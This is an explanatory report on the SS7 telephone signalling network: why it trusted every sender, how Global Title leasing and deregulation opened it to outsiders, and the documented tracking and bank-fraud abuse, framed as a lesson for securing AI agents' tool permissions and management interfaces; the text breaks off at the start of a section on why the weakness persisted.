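# SS7 and AI agents: what the exposure of a closed telephone signalling network suggests for agents' tool permissions and management interfaces

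## What was SS7 built to do, and why did it trust every sender?

Signalling System No. 7 (SS7) is the set of protocols telephone networks use to send one another control messages, such as requests to connect a call, deliver a text or report a subscriber's location. Engineers developed it in the 1970s, and operators of fixed-line, 2G and 3G networks still use it, especially to serve phones roaming abroad. *Introduction to CCITT Signalling System No. 7* (1993), a standard from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, the ITU, remains in force.

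SS7's security depended on limiting who could join the network. Exchanges carried out the commands they received, which did little harm while only a small group of telephone companies could send them. Exchanges kept working this way after access widened. ENISA's *Signalling Security in Telecom SS7/Diameter/5G* (2018), a study by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, counted more than 2,000 operators worldwide, nearly half of them virtual operators that resell capacity on other companies' networks. It also noted that an outsider could easily buy access. Abuse of telephone networks continues. Citizen Lab's *Bad Connection* (2026), from a research group at the University of Toronto, traces long-running espionage campaigns, one of them active in November 2024, that two surveillance vendors ran through the world's telecommunications networks.

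### One call and one text

Signalling is the exchange of control messages within and between telephone networks, as distinct from the calls and texts themselves. *Signaling Systems for Control of Telephone Switching* (Breen and Dahlbom, 1960) compares it to a gigantic "nerve system" running to and from the switching equipment, which is the brain. Mobile phones rely heavily on signalling when they roam.

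Suppose a subscriber of a Kenyan network lands in Lisbon and switches on her phone. The Portuguese network sees a foreign SIM card, asks the Kenyan network for the data it needs to check that the card is genuine, and reports that it is now serving the phone. The Kenyan network records the Portuguese network in her entry in its central subscriber register and sends back a list of the services she pays for. Her home network has now changed a record based on a foreign company's report, and it will use that record to route every call she receives.

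A friend in Toronto now calls her. Her number is Kenyan, so the Canadian network passes the call towards Kenya. The Kenyan network checks its register, which shows that her phone is in Portugal, and requests a temporary number for the phone from the Portuguese network. The Portuguese network reserves one and sends it back. The Kenyan network uses it to route the call to Lisbon, and her phone rings.

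A text takes a different route, going first to a message centre run by the friend's operator. The centre queries the Kenyan network to find out which exchange is serving the phone, then sends the text straight to that exchange in Portugal. So a Canadian company has asked a Kenyan company for the rough location of someone who is not its customer, and a machine in Kenya has replied immediately. Without that reply, the text would never arrive. Any rule that blocked such queries from foreign networks would also stop roaming.

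SS7 handles more than calls and texts. In a draft security report, 3GPP (2000), the partnership that writes the standards for mobile networks, said these networks used SS7 for tasks including subscriber authentication, location updates, call control and extras such as call forwarding. The records these tasks rely on are sensitive. Citizen Lab's *Finding You* (2023) ranks what mobile networks collect and store among the "most current and comprehensive dossiers of our life".

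Engineers use the term "control plane" for the part of a system that carries commands about what the system should do, as opposed to the content it handles. In the example, the request for a temporary number belongs to the control plane, while the conversation that follows is content. *Specifications of Signalling System No. 7* (1989), from the ITU's telephone standards committee, CCITT, made the same distinction for the digital networks then in preparation, with one plane for users and one for control.

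### From tones on the line to a separate channel

For most of the telephone's history, the two planes shared a wire. Ritchie and Menard (1978) recalled in *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling* that, with minor exceptions, the signals for each call had always travelled on the channel that carried the callers' voices. On long-distance lines, these signals were tones within the range of the human voice. The weakness of this in-band signalling was that an exchange could not distinguish a tone sent by another exchange from the same tone played into a handset.

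People found this out and built devices to exploit it. The best known was the "blue box", which let its owner make free calls around the world. The Stacks Reader's *The Blue Box Is Introduced* reproduces a scene from a 1971 *Esquire* article in which the maker of one told the journalist Ron Rosenbaum that it "gives you the power of a super operator". By January 1976, blue boxes had spread beyond hobbyists to "the Well-Heeled", according to a front-page *Wall Street Journal* story included in History of Phone Phreaking's *Some Historical Documents*.

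The solution was to take the signals off the talking channel and send them as data over a separate link, which a large group of lines could share. Engineers call this common-channel signalling. Electronic exchanges made it possible because their processors could send data directly to each other. Fraud was a minor motive for the change. Ritchie and Menard gave four reasons for replacing the tones. The tones were slow. A call across several links could take 10 to 20 seconds to connect, most of it signalling time. The tones could also express very few instructions. They were open to interference and fraud, which Ritchie and Menard cover together in a single sentence. Finally, they needed costly equipment at both ends of every voice channel.

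The idea was old. In a companion article to Ritchie and Menard's, C. A. Dahlbom and J. S. Ryan described a mechanical version that went on trial in 1922 and served 240 lines between New York and Philadelphia. In the 1960s, soon after standardising No. 5, an in-band system for undersea cables, CCITT began work on a modern common-channel successor. It approved Signalling System No. 6 in October 1968, ran field trials with eleven national administrations and private operators, and settled the final specification in 1972. AT&T put a closely related system into service in the United States in May 1976, on a link between Madison, Wisconsin, and Chicago.

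Work on SS7 soon followed, starting in the mid-1970s. CCITT adopted the first international version in 1980, and by the 1988 edition the specification listed mobile networks among its uses. SS7 was designed for digital links of 64,000 bits per second, compared with the 2,400 that No. 6 had used.

Separating signalling from the voice circuit stopped callers from issuing commands. A handset had no path to the signalling link, so a blue box on such a line produced only noise. But the exchanges had no new way to check whether a command was proper. Separation had cut off the people most likely to send improper commands, but any exchange connected to the signalling network could still send any command.

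### Three checks that SS7 lacked

Before acting on a command from another operator, a receiving exchange would need to check who sent the message (authentication) and whether that sender may have this particular request carried out (authorisation). It would also need to check integrity, which 3GPP's *3G Security; Network Domain Security; MAP application layer security* (2001) defines as the data not having been altered "in an unauthorised manner" along the way.

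They are separate checks, and passing one is little evidence of passing the others. If the Portuguese network really does send the Kenyan network a request to change the account of a subscriber who has never left Nairobi, and the request arrives exactly as sent, the Kenyan network should still refuse it.

SS7's integrity measures were designed to guard against noise and broken equipment, not deliberate tampering. CCITT set strict limits: no more than one message in ten million could be lost through a failure of the transport system, and no more than one in ten billion could arrive out of order. Each link had its own error detection and correction. But the error check used no secret, so anyone able to rewrite a message could also compute a matching check. 3GPP's draft of 2000 stated that parties could alter, inject or delete messages in the worldwide network "in an uncontrolled manner".

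SS7 had no authentication. Each message carried the numerical code of the signalling point that had supposedly sent it, but nothing in the message proved that it came from there. An exchange could identify the physical link that delivered a message, which was decent evidence of origin if the link ran directly from a neighbouring operator. But many messages came through intermediaries. CCITT's rules for the international network allowed two relay points between sender and recipient in normal operation and up to four during failures. The recipient could then identify the last relay from the link, but could not be certain who had written the message. *On Security Research Towards Future Mobile Network Generations* (2017) observed that, without authentication, the receiving network "cannot decide if the request is legitimate".

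The 1988 specification does contain something like authorisation. To prevent unauthorised use, CCITT described how two operators might agree to restrict the messages that one could send through the other. A relay point could then sort traffic by the link it used and by its stated origin and destination, but it did not check the operation requested in a message. The procedure was optional. An operator that identified an unauthorised message could discard it or give it "the same handling as authorized traffic". An operator that wished to complain was to do so "by administrative means" rather than through SS7, which in practice meant contacting another company.

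That passage shows that the designers had thought about misuse. Their example was a neighbouring network that, without an agreement to do so, sends signalling through an operator's relay point for calls that travel over other networks. They pictured a commercial dispute between two companies that already had a contract. Complaining to the other company is a sensible remedy for that, but it does nothing against a sender who has lied about who they are.

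### Why the trust made sense

The operators who first used SS7 had good reason to trust one another. GSMA's *SS7* (2025), from the trade association of mobile operators, describes state-owned networks with tightly controlled access, where operators took mutual trust for granted. 3GPP's 2001 specification gives the same explanation, saying that the lack of security had not seemed a problem because SS7 networks were "the provinces of a small number of large institutions". Most of these institutions were state administrations or national monopolies, and treaties governed their dealings. An operator that abused the network would have been easy to identify and would have had a great deal to lose. It would also have needed the other operators' cooperation to complete its own customers' calls.

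Failure was the risk that worried telephone engineers. Lost signalling could cut off a city, and CCITT wanted no signalling route to be out of action for more than ten minutes a year. Its performance standard states that the "most important security arrangement is redundancy", meaning spare links ready to take over. This was the ordinary sense of "security" for people whose job was to keep the telephones working, though it looks like a misuse to a reader trained in computer security.

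Cryptography would also have added delay and administrative work. CCITT's traffic models assumed an average message of 120 bits. A 32-bit authentication code, short by modern standards, would have made each message about a quarter longer, on links where milliseconds of delay mattered. Operators would also have had to agree on keys, country by country, to keep out intruders no one had yet encountered.

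The early operators' trust in one another seemed justified for a long time. In February 2000, 3GPP reported a number of accidents that had damaged a network and "very few deliberate actions". A network that cannot distinguish proper requests from improper ones will miss some abuse, so this evidence is weaker than it sounds. Still, nothing suggests that the early operators misjudged one another.

SS7 was safe if every party with a connection was trustworthy, but its designers, perhaps mistakenly, gave the protocol no way to check this. When it stopped being true, calls still connected and texts still arrived, so operators had no failure to investigate. Companies could even rent out their network addresses to third parties, a business known as Global Title leasing, and exchanges treated the tenants' messages no differently. According to ENISA, Diameter, which replaced SS7 in 4G networks, kept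 the same principles of interconnection.

Something similar may now be happening with AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that acts on a user's behalf by calling tools, often over many steps. A tool call is a structured request from the agent to outside software, for example to read a mailbox or make a payment. The most widely used standard for connecting agents to tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A management interface is the console, settings file or programming interface through which people configure an agent, grant it permissions, update it or stop it. GSMA compares SS7's mobile operations to API calls, which are requests that one program makes of another, and a tool call is the same kind of request. The question is how far these interfaces also depend on an assumption about who can reach them, and whether they have any check that would block a command once that assumption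 was no longer true.

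## How did outsiders gain access to the signalling network?

Access to SS7 widened over about thirty years as regulators promoted competition, phones began to roam, and telephone companies found that other businesses would pay to send signalling messages. Nobody decided to open the network to outsiders, and most of the newcomers had a legitimate reason to connect.

### Competition

In 1984 an antitrust settlement broke up AT&T, which had run most of the US telephone system. According to the Bell Labs paper *Evolving Network Services Applications of SS7 Signaling* (1989), hundreds of companies were by then selling long-distance service, while seven regional companies and a number of independents provided local service.

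The loss of anyone in charge probably mattered more than the number of companies. Before the break-up, hundreds of independent telephone companies had connected their networks to AT&T's Bell System, but Wohlstetter of the telephone company GTE observed that the whole network ran on Bell technology and largely by Bell's rules. After the break-up, competitors had to negotiate the rules among themselves.

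Regulators then made some access compulsory. In May 1986 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, introduced a policy called Open Network Architecture. *The Impact of the FCC's Open Network Architecture on NS/EP Telecommunications Security* (Olsen and Tebbutt, 1995) explains that the policy required large carriers to sell rival service providers the basic functions of their networks, including some signalling functions, on the same terms as they gave their own services. A carrier had to grant any request that met the FCC's criteria of demand, utility, technical feasibility and cost feasibility, which did not include security.

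In *Growing Vulnerability of the Public Switched Networks*, the US National Research Council (1989) advised the government on keeping telephones working in a national emergency. Its committee described plans to give outsiders access to the network's software and databases as "perhaps the most disturbing of the growing network vulnerabilities". Olsen and Tebbutt quote the committee's reasoning that in any group of users "some will be hostile", so admitting more users would admit more hostile ones, who would learn how to misuse the software by using it.

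The National Research Council committee's chapter *Public Switched Networks in the Year 2000* predicted that SS7 would become the main method of signalling between US exchanges by the mid-1990s, and that customers would control many network services themselves. The committee was right that access would widen, but it worried mostly about loss of service. In May 1988 a fire at a telephone exchange in Hinsdale, Illinois, had cut off tens of thousands of homes and businesses. The committee treated the fire as an early warning and feared that hackers and viruses would do similar damage. Its main conclusions did not mention the risk that a paying customer could quietly look up the location of someone's phone without disrupting service. A presidential advisory committee came closer to identifying this risk in 1990. According to Olsen and Tebbutt, it concluded that a resourceful adversary who manipulated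 network software could "monitor or disrupt" the communications of emergency services and other critical users.

Access continued to widen anyway. In 1996 the US Congress opened local telephone service to competition, which gave new local carriers a right to interconnect. By the end of the decade, a connection to the SS7 network cost about $10,000. Most European Union countries opened their telephone markets fully in 1998.

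Some engineers saw the problem at the time. *Re: Sausage making, SS7 and protocols* (Ashworth, 1997), a post to a mailing list for network operators, quoted and endorsed a message from another engineer, Sean Donelan, who wrote that deregulation was blurring the line between telephone companies and their users. He asked what telephone company would refuse an SS7 connection to an insurance company or university that had filed the paperwork to become a local carrier. Telephone companies trusted one another to send only properly checked information, and had complicated contracts that settled who would pay if someone broke that trust. Internet providers, by contrast, gave each other hardly more access than they gave strangers.

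Five years later, Donelan (2002), in *The view from the other side of the fence*, passed on notes from an industry meeting. In a talk called "Public Switched Network is Now Really Public", Dave Henderson of SEVIS Systems said that the telephone network had once been relatively closed and was now wide open.

### Roaming and internet protocols

Competition increased the number of carriers within each country, and roaming connected them across borders. The Kenyan network in the earlier example could vet every company it dealt with in Kenya and still receive commands from a company that a British or Portuguese operator had given access to the signalling network.

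Roaming also created work for intermediaries. If every pair among 2,000 operators signed an agreement, there would be about two million agreements. Many operators instead pay transit carriers to relay signalling between networks. A small operator can also use a larger one as a sponsor. The sponsor supplies a second, hidden mobile number on the customer's SIM card, and the customer roams under the sponsor's agreements. These services made roaming practical for small companies, but they also accustomed operators to receiving messages sent on behalf of companies they had never dealt with.

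The move to internet protocols made it easier to connect to SS7. *On Security Research Towards Future Mobile Network Generations* notes that operators now mostly carry SS7 over these protocols. A company can therefore send signalling from ordinary computers over a data connection. A newcomer still needed an operator or transit carrier to accept its messages, because SS7 was not open to the public internet. But equipment was no longer much of an obstacle, so security depended even more on how carefully operators and carriers chose their customers.

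### Signalling for sale

Many companies other than traditional telephone operators wanted to send signalling messages. A business that sends texts in bulk, such as appointment reminders or login codes, must first find out which exchange serves each recipient's phone. Virtual operators with their own core equipment must send messages to, and receive them from, the network whose radio masts they use. Smaller virtual operators often have no such equipment and hire another company to do the signalling for them.

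Other companies sold the answers to signalling requests. A number-lookup service might tell a business whether a mobile number is valid and which network it is on, which helps the business route calls and texts cheaply. A bank might pay to learn whether a customer's number has recently moved to a new SIM card, a possible sign of fraud. Some of these services also reported where a customer's phone was. Location requests were therefore part of an established trade, and an operator that received one had no simple way to tell a fraud check from surveillance.

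Some customers could send signalling without any telephone equipment of their own. *Global Titles and Mobile Network Security* (2025), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes how an operator might offer a programming interface that lets a customer's software send SS7 messages through the operator's equipment. Such a service may have a legitimate purpose, but customers can also use it to send malicious messages if the operator does not check who they are and what they request.

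### How Global Title leasing worked

To send signalling messages under its own control, a company needs an address that other networks can reply to. On SS7 this is usually a Global Title, a telephone number that operators use to route signalling messages between networks. It looks like an ordinary mobile number, but it identifies a piece of network equipment and is never assigned to a subscriber. UK operators create Global Titles from the blocks of +44 mobile numbers that Ofcom allocates to them.

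An operator could lease one of these addresses to another company. That company assigned the address to its own equipment, connected through the operator or a transit carrier, and could then exchange messages with mobile networks around the world. GSMA acknowledges that companies have gained SS7 access in this way "sometimes without proper identity verification".

In January 2023, before it banned the leasing of Global Titles in the UK, Ofcom questioned every active company that held UK mobile numbers, including operators in Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man, which also use +44. Of the 77 that replied, 37 had created Global Titles and seven said they let other companies use them. An eighth told Ofcom in August 2024 that it did so too. Although Ofcom allocates the numbers, it had to rely on the operators to tell it who was using them.

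The eight lessors had 81 leases with outside companies. According to the lessors, 22 were for roaming services, 22 for business texts, 18 for authentication services such as SIM-card checks, and ten for virtual operators. Four were for security testing, in which specialists probe an operator's defences at its request. Most of the remaining five were for similar communications services. The lessors were relying on what their lessees told them, however, and Ofcom's evidence linked some of the leased addresses to malicious signalling.

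An operator that received a message from a leased address could identify only the lessor. The message carried a British number as its origin, from a block that Ofcom had allocated to a British operator. SS7 provided no way to indicate that the British operator had leased the number, to whom, or for what purpose, so a recipient that wanted to know had to ask the lessor or the transit carrier. The recipient had never agreed to connect to the lessee and might not know it existed. Ofcom found that +44 addresses were attractive to attackers because foreign operators presumed that messages from those addresses were safe.

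The lessor could know almost as little about the messages. Under lessee-only routing, the lessee sent them straight to a transit carrier, bypassing the lessor's equipment, so the lessor could not inspect them. In its simplest form, the lease was only a commercial agreement that let someone else use a number. Lessee-only routing was once common, but in 2025 Ofcom knew of no current cases. All eight lessors said that lessees' traffic now passed through the lessors' own networks. Three received at least some of it through transit networks, which give less assurance than a private link that none of the traffic has taken another route.

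Six of the eight lessors said they monitored the traffic that passed through them to some extent, but only two kept signalling data for later analysis. Checks on new customers also varied. The second-largest lessor said that most of its business came through referrals from third parties it trusted, and that beyond a credit check it asked only about the proposed use. It also watched new lessees during a trial period.

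Lessees could also sub-lease the addresses to others, who then sent messages under the original operator's number. One lessor told Ofcom that some of its addresses had been sub-leased, under a contract that required checks on the new users and kept their traffic on its network. Six others said that none of theirs had been sub-leased. These denials are weak evidence, because one lessor told Ofcom that it did not believe sub-leasing could be detected directly.

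### A chain of companies

Suppose a British operator leases a Global Title to a company that sends appointment reminders by text. That company has spare capacity, so it sub-leases the Global Title to a firm that checks phone numbers for banks. The firm sells its checks through a website. One of its customers has registered as a fraud consultant but is really a private investigator hired to find the Kenyan subscriber now staying in Lisbon.

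The investigator enters the woman's phone number. The firm's equipment sends a request to the Kenyan network, which replies with the identity of the exchange serving her phone. The investigator then knows that the woman is in Portugal, and roughly where. Each company in the chain knows something about its immediate neighbours, but none can see the whole transaction.

| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see |
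|---|---|---|
| British operator (lessor) | Its contract with the texting company, and any messages that pass through its network | The investigator, the purpose of the request, and any messages that bypass its network |
| Texting company (lessee) | Its contracts with the operator and the number-checking firm | The firm's customers and their reasons for asking |
| Number-checking firm (sub-lessee) | The investigator's account and the number he enters | Whether he is who he says he is, and what he will do with the answer |
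| Investigator (customer) | The answer | Whose address the request carried and how it travelled |
| Kenyan network | A request from a British address about one of its subscribers | The lease, the sub-lease and everyone behind the British operator |

The British operator might have blocked every kind of message that a texting company does not need. Six of the eight lessors in Ofcom's survey applied such limits. That would stop the investigator from diverting the woman's calls, for example, but a texting company does need to find out which exchange is serving a phone. To catch the investigator's lookups, the operator would have to notice an odd pattern of requests, such as lookups that no text followed.

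All three contracts could contain sensible terms. The operator might permit only appointment reminders and forbid sub-leasing, and the number-checking firm might require its customers to have consent for every search. But the SS7 message includes none of these terms. Each contract extends the Kenyan network's trust in the British operator to another company, and SS7 has no way to record or limit that extension. The Kenyan network therefore treats the investigator's request as it would one from the British operator itself.

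Reporting cited by Ofcom offers some evidence of a real chain like this. *The Guardian* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported on invoices from 2018 that appeared to show that Rayzone, an Israeli intelligence company, had used an intermediary to lease a Global Title from an operator in the Channel Islands.

### Access without a contract

Some outsiders broke into equipment that was already connected, so they didn't need a contract. Olsen and Tebbutt, drawing on a US government study of electronic intrusion, reported that by the mid-1990s intruders had disrupted, mostly by accident, the relay points that route signalling messages. Intruders had also created accounts for themselves on the computers that control telephone services, and forwarded other people's calls. An intruder who controls an operator's equipment is harder to detect than a dishonest lessee, because the messages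 come from that operator's own machines. A protocol that authenticated the sending operator would not, by itself, have stopped such intruders.

Others used addresses that nobody had the right to use. Ofcom commissioned a study of malicious signalling from Enea, which supplies signalling firewalls to mobile operators, and compared Enea's examples of suspect +44 addresses with its own records. Each example was either a single address or a group from the same block of numbers. Lessors that Ofcom knew about had leased out 27 of the examples. Another 21 belonged to four operators that had told Ofcom they did not lease, so either these operators had sent the messages themselves or some had leased addresses after all. Enea chose the examples from traffic at its own customers' firewalls, so the proportions may not hold more widely.

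Another 17 came from blocks of numbers that Ofcom had allocated to four companies and later withdrawn, as it does when an operator goes out of business. Messages sent from these numbers still reached mobile networks.

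## What have outsiders done with SS7 access, and how good is the evidence?

Outsiders have used SS7 to track phones, intercept texts and steal money from bank accounts. Researchers have shown that outsiders can also use it to listen to calls and cut phones off from the network, but there is much less public evidence that anyone has done either maliciously.

Most of the evidence comes from telecoms operators, which rarely publish what they see, and from companies that sell them defences. In 2017 ENISA asked 39 operators in the European Union which attacks they had encountered.

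| Attack | Operators that had seen it (of 39) |
|---|---|
| Spam texts that evade charges | 33 |
| Messages with a false sender address | 22 |
| Location tracking | 19 |
| Subscriber fraud, such as evading bills | 16 |
| Interception of texts | 5 |
| Denial of service | 2 |
| Attacks on message routing | 2 |
| Interception of calls | 1 |

Twenty-four of the operators reported fewer than ten incidents a year, and three reported more than 100. These numbers could be too high or too low. ENISA thought that operators probably overstated location tracking, because a misconfigured foreign network can send requests that look just like an attack. But attacks also look like normal traffic, so operators can miss them, and about three in ten of those surveyed did not regularly monitor their signalling. Official statistics could not resolve this, because most EU countries applied the telecoms security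 rules only to outages, and ENISA had received few or no reports of signalling incidents in previous years.

### Public demonstrations

Researchers showed publicly that the attacks were possible. In December 2008 Tobias Engel showed the Chaos Communication Congress, an annual hackers' conference in Germany, that someone with SS7 access could work out roughly where a phone was from its number. According to Citizen Lab's *Finding You*, his talk at the December 2014 congress showed how basic software and an SS7 connection could enable "limitless surveillance operations". Karsten Nohl also spoke there about attacks on mobile networks. In April 2016 the US television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast a demonstration in which researchers eavesdropped on Congressman Ted Lieu, who had agreed to take part.

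A demonstration on a volunteer doesn't show how often spies or criminals do the same thing. Security tests at least gave some idea of how exposed the networks were. ENISA cites a study in which researchers attacked mobile networks and succeeded in 80 per cent of their attempts to deny service, 77 per cent of attempts to extract data and 67 per cent of attempts at fraud.

### Tracking phones

The most detailed figures on successful tracking concern operators with legitimate access to the network. Between October and December 2019, Saudi Arabia's three largest mobile operators sent one US network almost eight million requests for the locations of Saudi phones roaming on it. *The Guardian* revealed the tracking, and Citizen Lab later published the counts. Each answer identified the radio mast serving the phone. On 29 November the operators located each phone about every 11 minutes on average,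 and in every hour of that day the requests succeeded for at least 97 per cent of the phones.

The US network answered the Saudi operators' requests because an operator may need to ask about its own roaming customers. It should have refused the same requests from an operator with no connection to those customers. But normal network operation did not explain why the Saudi operators asked so often. Citizen Lab concluded that the tracking was probably state-sponsored, though its purpose was not entirely clear. Authentication would not have prevented it, because the requests came from the Saudi operators themselves. To prevent it, the US operator would have had to judge whether so many requests were reasonable.

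Outsiders have tracked individuals too. In 2018 someone used SS7, among other methods, to locate Princess Latifa, a daughter of Dubai's ruler, as she tried to flee the emirate. According to the technology news site 404 Media, *The Guardian* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in 2020 that the trackers had used networks in the Channel Islands.

Recorded attempts far outnumber confirmed cases like hers. According to Citizen Lab, about 171 networks in 100 countries sent targeted location requests to African mobile operators in the first half of 2023. Some of the requests came from Gmobile, a Vietnamese operator whose parent company belongs to the country's Ministry of Public Security. The figures come from monitoring that relies on signalling firewalls, which screen messages from other networks, so they include only requests that someone recognised as suspicious.

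### Two campaigns over several years

In *Bad Connection*, published in April 2026, Citizen Lab traced suspicious location requests through the companies that carried them. The investigation, by Gary Miller and Swantje Lange, began in late 2024 with unusual entries in firewall logs. Cellusys, which sells signalling firewalls, supplied records going back to 2022, and three other telecoms companies shared data or helped with the analysis. Miller and Lange compared the messages with the addresses and routes that operators declare to one another through the GSMA. They also checked internet routing records and regulators' public registers of who holds which numbers.

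Miller and Lange grouped the requests by looking for bursts of messages about the same phone that arrived from several operators within a short time. They then compared how the messages were put together. Messages from unrelated operators' equipment should differ in small ways, but these shared unusual features, which suggested that one central system was generating them. Miller and Lange then searched older records for the same features and addresses and ended up with two campaigns, whose actors they call STA1 and STA2.

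STA1's best-documented target was a company executive whom a Middle Eastern operator described as a "VVIP". On 25 November 2024, over about four hours, STA1 sent location requests for the executive's phone under the identities of eleven operators in nine countries, using SS7 and Diameter. Many of the attempts failed, and Citizen Lab does not report that any succeeded. Citizen Lab links STA1 to more than 500 tracking attempts since November 2022, against customers of operators in countries including Thailand, South Africa, Norway and Bangladesh.

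STA2 was far more active, with more than 15,700 tracking attempts since October 2022. In February 2025 it also sent one target a hidden text that ordered the SIM card to report the phone's location. Operators use hidden texts to change phone settings remotely. The attack relied on a program on some SIM cards that carries out such commands without checking who sent them. A firewall blocked the text before it reached the phone. Enea, the firewall supplier that later worked for Ofcom, had exposed this kind of attack in 2019 and said a private company working with governments was using it.

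These totals count attempts, so we can infer little from them about how often the tracking worked. A request that reached a network without a firewall would probably leave no trace in Cellusys's records. Cellusys also has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the threat.

Still, the pattern is hard to explain as faulty equipment. A misconfigured machine might send thousands of stray requests, but it would not track one executive under the names of eleven operators. One address from a Rwandan operator's range had produced more than 600 events since 2022, all of them location tracking. Citizen Lab identified a Swedish address as a frequent source of tracking in its 2023 report, yet recorded over 1,700 more attacks from it between October 2023 and April 2025.

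The senders of the requests were harder to identify, because they could have leased or forged the operators' addresses. For five of the ten SS7 addresses that Citizen Lab checked, the messages had entered the international network through a different carrier from the one the operator had declared. That suggests a third party was sending them.

Citizen Lab did not attribute either campaign to a government or organisation. It thought STA1 was probably a commercial surveillance platform that served government intelligence agencies. For STA2 it found "clear links" to Fink Telecom Services, a Swiss company that journalists had already connected with phone surveillance, though it could not rule out that someone had forged the company's identifiers. One piece of evidence was that tracking attempts often came from addresses associated with Fink and with STA2 on the same day. This is weak by itself,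 since an actor that makes thousands of attempts will share many days with any other active tracker. Fink and STA2 also formatted their network names the same way, which is better evidence, but a forger could have copied the format.

Three operators' networks appeared repeatedly as entry points: 019Mobile in Israel, Tango Networks UK, and Airtel Jersey, now part of the Sure group. Six days before publication, Citizen Lab wrote to all three. 019Mobile and Sure replied, and Citizen Lab said that 019Mobile's assertions did not change its conclusions. Citizen Lab does not believe that 019Mobile carried out the attacks itself.

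### Stolen bank codes

In January 2017 criminals used SS7 to steal from bank customers in Germany. The banks texted customers a code to authorise each transfer. The thieves first tricked their victims into revealing their login details and phone numbers, then used a foreign operator's network to redirect the texts to their own phones. Finextra's *Hackers exploit SS7 telco flaw to raid German bank accounts* reports that O2, the victims' mobile operator, confirmed the attack to the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*.

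O2's confirmation makes this unusually good evidence of a crime committed through SS7. According to IBTimes UK's *SS7 hack*, though, it remained unclear which banks were involved and how much the thieves took.

The theft depended on misplaced trust by both O2 and the banks. O2's network acted on messages from a foreign network about O2's own customers, much as the Kenyan network did when its subscriber landed in Lisbon. The banks assumed that only the customer could read a text sent to the customer's number. SS7 access alone would not have been enough, because the thieves also needed the customers' login details.

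The case also showed that ordinary criminals could get SS7 access. Until then its abusers had typically been governments and surveillance contractors, according to *We Were Warned About Flaws in the Mobile Data Backbone for Years* (2017), a news article republished by Rep. Lieu's office. In 2019 the news site Motherboard reported that criminals were emptying British bank accounts in a similar way. *Preventing Location Tracking via Diameter and SS7* (2024), an FCC filing by the US privacy group EPIC, cites that report as evidence of continuing fraud.

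### Calls and outages

Listening to calls is harder than tracking a phone because, according to ENISA, the attacker has to keep a connection open and wait for the victim to communicate. That may be why only one of the 39 operators had seen interception, though ENISA expected it to increase as tools became publicly available. In its sample of STA1's activity, Citizen Lab classes two requests from September 2023 as attempts to intercept communications, but the sample doesn't show whether they worked.

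Evidence of deliberate disruption is weaker still. ENISA lists a denial of service on one operator, citing a press report about a breakdown at Telenor in Norway. In what was probably the same outage, about a million people had trouble making calls, and Oslo's fire service advised anyone in danger to find a phone on a rival network. *Trouble hits Telenor's mobile network*, on newsinenglish.no, reported that Telenor's managers blamed a "network error" and had begun investigating. ENISA's list mixes real attacks with demonstrations, and gives no culprit or motive for the Telenor case.

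Most documented abuse of SS7 has left phone service running, unlike the attacks that the National Research Council's committee feared in 1989. Surveillance is more effective when the target's phone works normally, and the German thieves needed the network to keep delivering the banks' texts.

### Did it happen in the United States?

In March 2024 the FCC asked whether anyone had successfully used SS7 or Diameter to obtain the locations of US providers' users since 2018. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade body, replied that AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and UScellular "have not detected such incidents" since 2018.

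Kevin Briggs, a senior telecommunications adviser at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gave the FCC a very different account. According to 404 Media, he said that one person in the United States was tracked in March 2022 and three subscribers in April 2022. He called these examples "the tip of the proverbial iceberg" and said he had also seen information about attackers monitoring calls and texts and delivering spyware. CISA said he had not written in his official capacity. In June 2023, the agency had told Senator Ron Wyden that it had reached no conclusions about the full impact of SS7 tracking.

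CTIA and Briggs could both have been sincere. CTIA described what the carriers had detected, and T-Mobile said only that no successful attempts had taken place "to the best of" its knowledge. Requests that get through a carrier's filters have usually passed as ordinary roaming traffic, so the carrier has no incident to record. The person whose phone is located notices nothing and has no reason to complain. A carrier could therefore sincerely report that it knew of no successful attacks even if it had missed every one.

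CTIA and Briggs may also have been talking about different networks. CTIA's statement covered four carriers, while Briggs referred to any provider operating in the United States. He believed that some small US companies had leased Global Titles to foreign entities.

The four carriers' reports of detecting nothing also depend on what they counted as an incident. The Saudi operators sent their eight million requests in late 2019, within the period those reports covered. Citizen Lab did not name the US network that answered the requests. It may have belonged to another carrier, or one of the four may have answered them because it considered it legitimate for a foreign operator to ask about its own customers.

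Briggs's evidence was second-hand. He wrote that he had "seen reporting" of the 2022 incidents, and he identified neither the victims nor the networks. But his job may well have given him information the carriers lacked, and Wyden, whose staff he had briefed, called him "an extremely credible expert". The carriers' failure to detect attacks does little to contradict him, because the dispute is about how well they detect them. EPIC asked the FCC to investigate and audit the carriers, which would be a better test than comparing their statements. T-Mobile opposed having to give the FCC its security audits. AT&T said it had already shared confidential information about known SS7 threats.

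CTIA has since played down the importance of SS7. In November 2026 it told Bloomberg that the 4G and 5G networks Americans rely on every day do not use the protocol, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026). This is only partly reassuring, because those networks use Diameter for most roaming, and both of the campaigns in *Bad Connection* sent location requests over Diameter as well as SS7.

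### Salt Typhoon

SS7 seems to have played only a small part in the best-known recent attack on US telephone companies. Salt Typhoon, a suspected Chinese hacking group, broke into at least nine US telecoms and broadband providers, including Verizon and AT&T, and targeted the phones of leading politicians, among them Donald Trump. A former US official told Bloomberg that the group had used SS7 for some early reconnaissance. That official and a second one said it had not used SS7 to break into the companies' networks, Claims Journal reports. Both spoke anonymously, and only the first made the claim about reconnaissance.

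If they are right, Salt Typhoon is poor evidence of what SS7 access allows, because the group broke into the companies' systems rather than sending them commands from outside. Other intruders have combined the two methods. Citizen Lab lists Liminal Panda, a group with links to China that compromised telecoms operators and used its own signalling tools to collect subscriber information, call records and texts.

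## Why did a known weakness stay open for so long?

SS7 stayed insecure mainly because the operators who would have had to pay for repairs seldom suffered from the abuse themselves. A lack of technology was a smaller problem. In 2001, seven years before Tobias Engel's first public demonstration, 3GPP published a way to authenticate mobile signalling with cryptography, but operators hardly used it.

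### A repair that needed everyone

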